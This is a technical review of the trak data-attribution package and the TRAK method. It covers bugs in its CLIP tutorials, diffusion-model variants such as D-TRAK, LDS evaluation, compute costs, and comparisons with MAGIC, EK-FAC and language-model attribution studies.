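All three tutorials pass a class as the task, as in `task=CLIPModelOutput`, but trak's API reference specifies an instance. TRAKer creates an instance only if the task is a string. If the task is a class, the gradient code can still call `get_output`, but its call to `get_out_to_loss_grad` is missing one argument, so the first `featurize` call stops with an error. Using a built-in string or adding parentheses after the class name avoids this. A custom class also needs its own `__init__` method, because `AbstractModelOutput` declares that method abstract and Python can't create an instance without it. The tutorial's skeleton for custom classes omits this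 method.

With that fixed, the CLIP tutorial would return only zero scores. Its loop featurizes one image-caption pair at a time, and `get_out_to_loss_grad` computes probabilities within the batch it receives. With only one caption in the batch, p is 1 and the weight is 0. TRAKer's `finalize_scores` then multiplies the scores by the average weights, which are also 0.

Larger batches give an error. The other built-in classes return their weights as a column, but the CLIP class returns a flat list, and NumPy will not write a flat list of two or more weights into trak's one-column array. A small subclass repairs this:

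```python
from trak.modelout_functions import CLIPModelOutput

class CLIPOutput(CLIPModelOutput):
    def get_out_to_loss_grad(self, model, weights, buffers, batch):
        w = super().get_out_to_loss_grad(model, weights, buffers, batch)
        return w.unsqueeze(-1)            # one column

tracer = TRAKer(model=model, task=CLIPOutput(), train_set_size=n)
```

Even then, the weights depend on the batch size, because the code compares each pair only with the others in the batch passed to `featurize`. Park and colleagues trained their CLIP models with batches of 600. Picking the right caption is much easier in a batch of 16, so the weights are lower. If the last batch had only one pair, that pair would still get a weight of 0.

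The sampler for the simulated batch has a separate error. It passes the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on to PyTorch's `multinomial` function, which treats them as weights, so it draws pair i with a probability proportional to i. It never draws the first pair, and about three quarters of a sample from 50,000 pairs comes from the second half. This does little harm if the pairs are in random order, but if they are sorted by source or subject, the later ones dominate the comparison. Shuffling the loader for `get_embeddings` prevents this.

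The problem is worse for small datasets. `get_embeddings` allocates one row for each pair specified by its `size` argument and fills the unused rows with zeros, but the sampler treats all rows as real. With 10,000 pairs and the default size of 50,000, about 96% of each simulated batch would be zeros. Users should set `size` to the number of pairs they have.

### Diffusion models

trak has no built-in output for models that generate images, so researchers have had to choose one. Most such models are diffusion models. In training, a diffusion model receives an image with added noise and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each of many timesteps. The training loss is the squared difference between the true noise ε and the predicted noise ε_θ, averaged over timesteps.

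*The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) attributes individual timesteps instead of the finished image. Its method, which later researchers call Journey-TRAK, uses an f that measures a property of the images the model could still produce from a half-finished one, such as their likelihood. Computing the gradient for a single step takes only one backward pass.

In one example image, a horse took shape roughly between steps 650 and 500, with steps counting down to zero. The training images with the most positive influence began to show horses around step 575, and those with the most negative influence also began to show horses after about step 500. The same training image can help at one step and hinder at a later one, and a single score for the finished image would not show this change.

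Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, computed attribution scores for finished images. They began with the training loss as f, which makes every weight 1, and found by chance that other functions worked better. Their method, D-TRAK, uses the gradient of ‖ε_θ‖², the squared length of the predicted noise, whether or not the prediction is right. This choice has no theoretical justification, because the goal is still to predict the loss.

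The table gives their LDS for newly generated images, using one trained model and 32,768 projected dimensions. The ArtBench sets contain paintings.

| Training data | Timesteps | Journey-TRAK | TRAK (loss as f) | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 10 | 0.077 | 0.058 | 0.188 |
| | 100 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.257 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.111 |
| | 100 | 0.073 | 0.103 | 0.161 |
| ArtBench-2 | 10 | 0.060 | 0.078 | 0.242 |
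| | 100 | 0.114 | 0.200 | 0.265 |
| ArtBench-5 | 10 | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.216 |
| | 100 | 0.133 | 0.195 | 0.239 |

D-TRAK with 10 timesteps beat TRAK with 100 on all four datasets. The comparison is unfair to Journey-TRAK, which its developers designed for half-finished images. Zheng and colleagues also removed the 1,000 training images with the highest scores, retrained the model and generated new images from the same random seeds. On ArtBench-2, the median similarity between the new and original generated images was 0.769 after removing the images D-TRAK scored highest and 0.840 after removing TRAK's, so the images D-TRAK identified had more influence on the model's output.

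Zheng and colleagues explain this by comparing the two gradients. The gradient of the loss is 2(ε_θ − ε) · ∇ε_θ, and the gradient of D-TRAK's function is 2ε_θ · ∇ε_θ. They infer that D-TRAK's version retains more of the information in ∇ε_θ. A likely reason is that ε_θ − ε shrinks as the model learns, so the gradient of the loss mostly reflects leftover errors. When they replaced the factor multiplying ∇ε_θ with ηε_θ − (1 − η)ε, the LDS was lowest at η = 0.5, which corresponds to the loss. It rose towards both ends, including η = 0, where only the true noise remains. D-TRAK also worked best on the final checkpoint, whereas TRAK did better on an earlier one. Both results fit this explanation, but Zheng and colleagues say they have no satisfactory theory.

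The result is less surprising given that Park and colleagues had already advised against using the loss as f. Zheng and colleagues point out that in the original classification tests, the gradient of the log-odds predicted even the loss better than the gradient of the loss did. Part of D-TRAK's advantage is also that it needs less computation. On ArtBench-2, TRAK came close to D-TRAK with 1,000 timesteps and the best checkpoint, but finding that checkpoint means repeating the attribution many times.

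Researchers have continued to vary what they attribute. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) treats the loss and the model's direct output as two of many possible choices for the model-output function f, and *Concept-TRAK* (2025) attributes individual concepts in an image rather than the whole image.

D-TRAK needs only a short custom class in trak. `get_output` adds noise to the image at several timesteps and returns the average squared length of the predicted noise. `get_out_to_loss_grad` returns a column of ones. If f is instead the plain loss, with the same weights, the signs have the opposite meaning from a classifier's, so a positive score means that the training example lowered the target's loss.

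## The package as a tool and a baseline in later research

Researchers who use trak or propose an alternative usually evaluate the attribution scores with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For each target, the LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across models trained on random, equal-sized subsets of the data. Researchers then average it over many targets.

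Suppose four training examples have scores of 5, 2, −1 and −3. The predicted output for a subset is the sum of its examples' scores, so the predictions for {1, 2}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {3, 4} are 7, 2, 1 and −4. If the models trained on these subsets output 2.0, 1.1, 1.4 and 0.3, the predictions have the two middle subsets in the wrong order, and the LDS is 0.8.

The LDS compares only ranks, so the arbitrary scale of trak's scores doesn't affect it. Randomness in training is a bigger problem, because two models trained on the same subset start from different parameters and see the data in a different order, and no attribution method can predict the resulting difference. The LDS also depends on how much data the subsets leave out and which output the scores have to predict, so an LDS of 0.4 in one paper can be a better result than 0.5 in another.

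### The 2023 results and their cost

Park and colleagues measured the LDS on CIFAR-2, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and QNLI. They varied the number of models that TRAK averaged over and compared TRAK with several older methods, including datamodels, influence functions and TracIn. The datamodels method trains thousands of models on random subsets of the training data, then fits a linear regression that predicts the output from the subset. Influence functions estimate how the trained parameters would change if one example had slightly more weight, using the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. TracIn sums inner products between training and target gradients over several checkpoints and does not need the inverse Hessian.

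Park and colleagues report in their blog post *TRAK-ing Model Behavior with Data* that TRAK took 17 hours on one A100 GPU for BERT on QNLI, and that its scores were more accurate than those of datamodels that took 125 GPU-days, or about 175 times as long. TRAK's documentation gives about two hours on eight A100s, which is nearly the same total. A table in the TRAK paper lists 640 minutes for TRAK and 176,000 for datamodels, a ratio of 275. These figures fit the maintainers' claim that TRAK needs two to three orders of magnitude less compute than methods of similar accuracy.

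TRAK also reduced the computation needed for tasks that build on attribution scores. One such task is finding a set of training images whose removal makes a retrained model misclassify a given test image. In *TRAK*, Park and colleagues show that scores from 100 models did this about as well on CIFAR-10 as datamodels from 50,000 models. They also used TRAK scores to identify image features that a classifier relies on when trained with data augmentation but not without it. The scores led to the same feature as datamodels had, spider webs as a cue for spiders, with a hundredth of the computation.

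The comparison with influence functions was less even. TRAK used gradients from every layer, but Park and colleagues computed the influence-function gradients only on the network's last layer, because with more layers the inversion diverged or ran out of memory. They did help the baselines by averaging them over several models, which the original versions of most of these methods do not do. EK-FAC, a version of influence functions that approximates the Hessian layer by layer and works on large networks, became a standard baseline only after a language-model study in August 2023, so the original evaluation could not have included it as one.

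### Running, rewriting and quoting TRAK

Some researchers run the package itself. *STRIDE* (2026), which proposes a competing attribution method, uses the official package as a baseline. Its experiments use the `image_classification` task and trak's default of a separate projector for each checkpoint, with half precision turned off on the CPU. They set the regularization constant to 0.001, which is not the default, and the constant's effect depends on the network. Quanda, a toolkit for evaluating attribution methods, wraps the original code in its own interface.

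Other researchers use a rewrite of TRAK, such as the one in TRAIS-Lab's library dattri, which has its own TRAK class and takes only the projection from fast_jl. Users describe the model, the checkpoints, the training loss and the output to attribute in one `AttributionTask` object, and can then switch from TRAK to another method by changing the class name. TRAIS-Lab also added dropout ensembling, which switches off random parts of a single model in several different ways and treats the results as separate models, so users don't have to train more. Results from dattri are evidence about the TRAK method but little evidence about the trak package, because a rewrite may not share the package's peculiarities, such as the rescaled inverse.

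Bergson, EleutherAI's library for language models, is less closely related to trak. It stores randomly projected gradients in an index on disk, which users can search with a new query. It also implements EK-FAC and MAGIC, a newer method described below. Its basic search can scale every gradient to unit length before comparing them, which TRAK doesn't do.

A third group of papers includes TRAK only as a row in a table, sometimes without any measure of its accuracy. One example is *Traceprop* (2026), which collects attribution data during training. In its timing test, Traceprop was 60 to 242 times faster than computing gradients after training for one checkpoint, and 301 to 1,211 times faster than a TRAK ensemble of five checkpoints. The second range is five times the first, so the only thing about TRAK it reflects is the number of checkpoints. The test covered only the last block of the network.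 The LDS results for Traceprop come from a different and much smaller model, because measuring LDS on the large models would have required retraining them hundreds of times.

### Adoption and upkeep

On 14 March 2025, trak had 201 stars, 26 forks and 9 watchers on GitHub, according to RepositoryStats' page *MadryLab / trak*. It had 46 closed issues and 7 open ones, and the latest of its 203 commits was four months old.

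In November 2026, the latest version of traker on PyPI was still 0.3.2, released on 17 January 2024. The latest version of fast-jl, which provides the CUDA kernels, was still 0.1.3. PyTorch and CUDA have changed in the almost three years since traker's last release.

These counts are a poor guide to how much researchers use the package. People star repositories that they never install, and automated test systems inflate download counts by installing the same package repeatedly. Someone who computes TRAK scores with dattri isn't counted in trak's statistics, even though the experiment may depend on fast_jl. Citations overstate use, because most papers that cite TRAK never ran trak. The installation problems with fast_jl and the errors in the CLIP class suggest that the code is unfinished, although an inactive repository can also be a sign of finished code.

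### The 2024 benchmark

In 2024, TRAIS-Lab published the first broad comparison of TRAK with other methods in a common library. The benchmark also covers influence functions, TracIn and representer point selection, which expresses a prediction as a weighted sum over training examples. The models range from logistic regression on handwritten digits to a Music Transformer with 13.3 million parameters, and no training set has more than 5,000 examples.

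On neural networks, TRAK was the only method that TRAIS-Lab rated "much better than random", both for the LDS and for finding mislabeled training examples. Influence functions did well on the linear model. TRAIS-Lab also removed single examples and compared the actual change in output with the predicted change. On neural networks, no method, including TRAK, did better than chance on this test. A likely reason is that the effect of one example is smaller than the random variation between training runs.

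The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. It left out EK-FAC, which TRAIS-Lab has since added to dattri, and its largest model was about a tenth the size of BERT-base.

### MAGIC and single-model attribution

The most lopsided result against TRAK is in *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025). Andrew Ilyas also helped write the TRAK paper and is one of trak's three listed maintainers. *MAGIC* introduced a method that computes the influence function exactly by differentiating through the whole training run. The method starts from the final model and works backwards through every training step, adding up how much each example's weight affected the output.

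MAGIC was tested on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and the two-billion-parameter language model Gemma-2B fine-tuned to follow instructions. When random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images were removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the existing methods TRAK and EK-FAC. On Gemma-2B, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing.

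However, this test poses a different problem from the one TRAK addresses. TRAK averages over models to predict the average behavior of a newly trained model. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data, and asked how one particular training run would have turned out with less data. They call this the harder problem because perfect predictions for single runs give a perfect average, but not the other way round. Fixing the parameters and order also removes the random variation that limits the LDS in the usual test, so 0.96 is not comparable with the scores from 2023.

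A further weakness is that Ilyas and Engstrom do not state the number of checkpoints, the projection dimension or the regularization constant they used for TRAK. They also do not state whether TRAK's model-output function was the loss, which they were predicting, or the log-odds. Ilyas knows the method very well, so a careless setup is unlikely, but other researchers cannot check or repeat it.

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses TRAK in a setup much closer to the original algorithm. Each model trains on a random half of the data. Within each group of models, the experimenters average the gradient part of the score and the training weights separately and then multiply the two averages, as trak does. They then average the results over several groups. The EK-FAC scores can also be averaged over several models, so both methods can benefit from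 an ensemble.

MAGIC takes about 15 minutes on an A100 to attribute each CIFAR-10 test image. TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long for the first image but almost no time for each additional one. By these figures, TRAK becomes faster overall somewhere between 20 and 100 images. MAGIC would take more than 100 days to attribute all 10,000 test images.

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the result only slightly and predictably. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) tested Bergson's version of MAGIC on long runs and found that the gradient the method carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step, or 50 to 150 times over a thousand steps. About a quarter of the scores for a full run were infinite or undefined. Clipping the gradient fixed that, but the LDS was then only about 0.2. Over some shorter stretches of training, MAGIC reached 0.57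 to 0.99, while plain inner products of gradients stayed between −0.08 and 0.21. MAGIC is therefore more accurate than TRAK where it works, but it is not yet a general replacement.

### Regularization and projection dimension

Park and colleagues describe TRAK as having only two hyperparameters, the projection dimension and the number of models, apart from optional thresholding. They added no regularization because TRAK's matrix ΦᵀΦ comes from a linearized model and can't have negative eigenvalues, and because, they argue, the random projection already regularizes it. Influence functions need a constant added to the Hessian's diagonal to make the inverse usable, since a deep network's Hessian can have negative eigenvalues.

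Later results contradict this in some settings. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) uses TRAK and D-TRAK as baselines for crediting the people whose images trained an image generator. On Post-Impressionist paintings and fashion photographs, the LDS of both methods hardly depended on whether the projection had 4,096 or 32,768 dimensions, but it depended strongly on the regularization constant. A comparison that tries only one constant can therefore make TRAK look much worse than it is.

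Both positions make sense given the number of training examples involved. In all four of the original LDS tasks, Park and colleagues had at least 2.5 times as many training examples as projected dimensions, so they could leave the constant at zero. That is not always possible with smaller training sets.

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect the constant to matter. For a classifier, TRAK's weighted training gradients are the negatives of the loss gradients in an influence function, and TRAK differs mainly in the matrix it inverts. It is therefore close to influence functions that replace the Hessian with the Fisher matrix, which is built from products of loss gradients. In the paper's experiments, which used models from dattri, most attribution methods were sensitive to some of their settings. For many methods, one of the most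 important settings was how long the model had trained, which a user of a finished model cannot change.

A small projection can also spoil the ranking of TRAK's scores, according to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), which follows the error through each step of the method. Replacing the network with a linear model distorts the size of the scores but keeps much of their order, and the shortcut for estimating the effect of removing one example does little harm. The distortion in size agrees with MAGIC's experiments, where TRAK's predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude and Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them for their plots.

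A test in that work compares training examples that are correlated with the target to examples that are not. For the true influences, the 5th percentile of the correlated group was 1.66 times the 95th percentile of the other group. TRAK's scores still separated the groups when the projection had half the original dimensions, with a ratio of 1.11. The ratio fell to 0.89 at a quarter of the dimensions and 0.42 at a tenth, so the groups overlapped. These fractions can't serve as a rule for real networks, because trak's default of 2,048 dimensions is less than a thousandth of the number of parameters in its tutorial model, and projections that small have often worked. But the results are a reason to try more than one projection dimension before concluding that TRAK fails on a task.

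### Language models

For language models, alternatives to TRAK include methods that don't use gradients. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, covers choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased text, and tracing facts to their sources. No method was best on every task, and simple baselines that do no attribution were sometimes good enough.

Yu, Wang and colleagues examined why attribution fails on such tasks in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). They fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents the model had learned each one from. Some documents describe a made-up function that always returns the same value. An attribution method then has to find the N documents that an answer was learned from, and its recall is the share of those documents that appear in its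 top N.

With one document per fact, TRAK's recall was about 0.9 and EK-FAC's was 0.70. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK's recall fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell to 0.45. When Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents that copied the wording of the questions, TRAK's recall dropped to almost zero. The keyword search BM25 did well throughout, helped by the functions' distinctive names.

TRAK's decline may come partly from its formula. If 50 documents have nearly the same gradient, the matrix inverse in the formula divides the credit among them, so each gets about a fiftieth and can easily rank below unrelated documents with noisy scores. Each document's true influence probably shrinks too, because Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps roughly constant. The model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only four times when there were 50.

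They reimplemented TRAK and used only the final checkpoint. They projected the gradients to 4,000 dimensions, as Park and colleagues had for BERT, and also tried 126,976. Most of their collections had fewer than 4,000 documents, so ΦᵀΦ had no inverse without regularization. They regularized it with a small constant, one millionth of the average diagonal entry of the matrix of inner products between documents. The gradients covered only the 129.9 million parameters of the LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that fine-tuning adjusts while the original ones stay fixed. For the invented functions, training also changed the embeddings of the new words, which the gradients left out. This put every gradient-based method in the test at a disadvantage, but the single checkpoint and the small constant may have hurt TRAK in particular.

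The training weight had the largest effect on TRAK's position. Yu and colleagues set each document's weight to 1 minus the average probability the model gives the document's words. They then tried TRAK without the weight on FTRACE-TREX, the fact-tracing dataset Park and colleagues had used with mT5. Removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining lowered the model's accuracy on the facts by 40%, compared with 8% when TRAK used the weight.

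| Method | Accuracy drop, standard version | Accuracy drop, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |
| Inner product of gradients | 7% | 23% |

A larger drop is better because it means the method found documents the model depended on. For the other two methods, the revised version uses the gradient of the log-odds instead of the loss and counts only the ten highest-scoring words in each document. Standard TRAK is barely better than plain inner products, but revised TRAK beats standard EK-FAC.

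On CIFAR-2, by contrast, the weight had improved TRAK's predictions. Park and colleagues derived it for a classifier that makes one prediction per example. A document contains hundreds of predictions, and an average over them barely reflects the few words that state the fact. If the model has learned those words well, the weight also suppresses the evidence the user is looking for. It is therefore worth comparing scores with and without the weight when applying trak to a language model. The comparison requires only a custom output class that sets the weight to one.

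The number of models may also matter, since Park and colleagues had averaged scores over ten mT5 models and found a drop much larger than 8% on this dataset.

TRAK was still faster. For 500 documents, Yu and colleagues needed 0.33 hours on an A100 to compute TRAK scores at both projection dimensions. The job that computed the EK-FAC scores took 2.85 hours, but it also computed scores for two simpler gradient methods.
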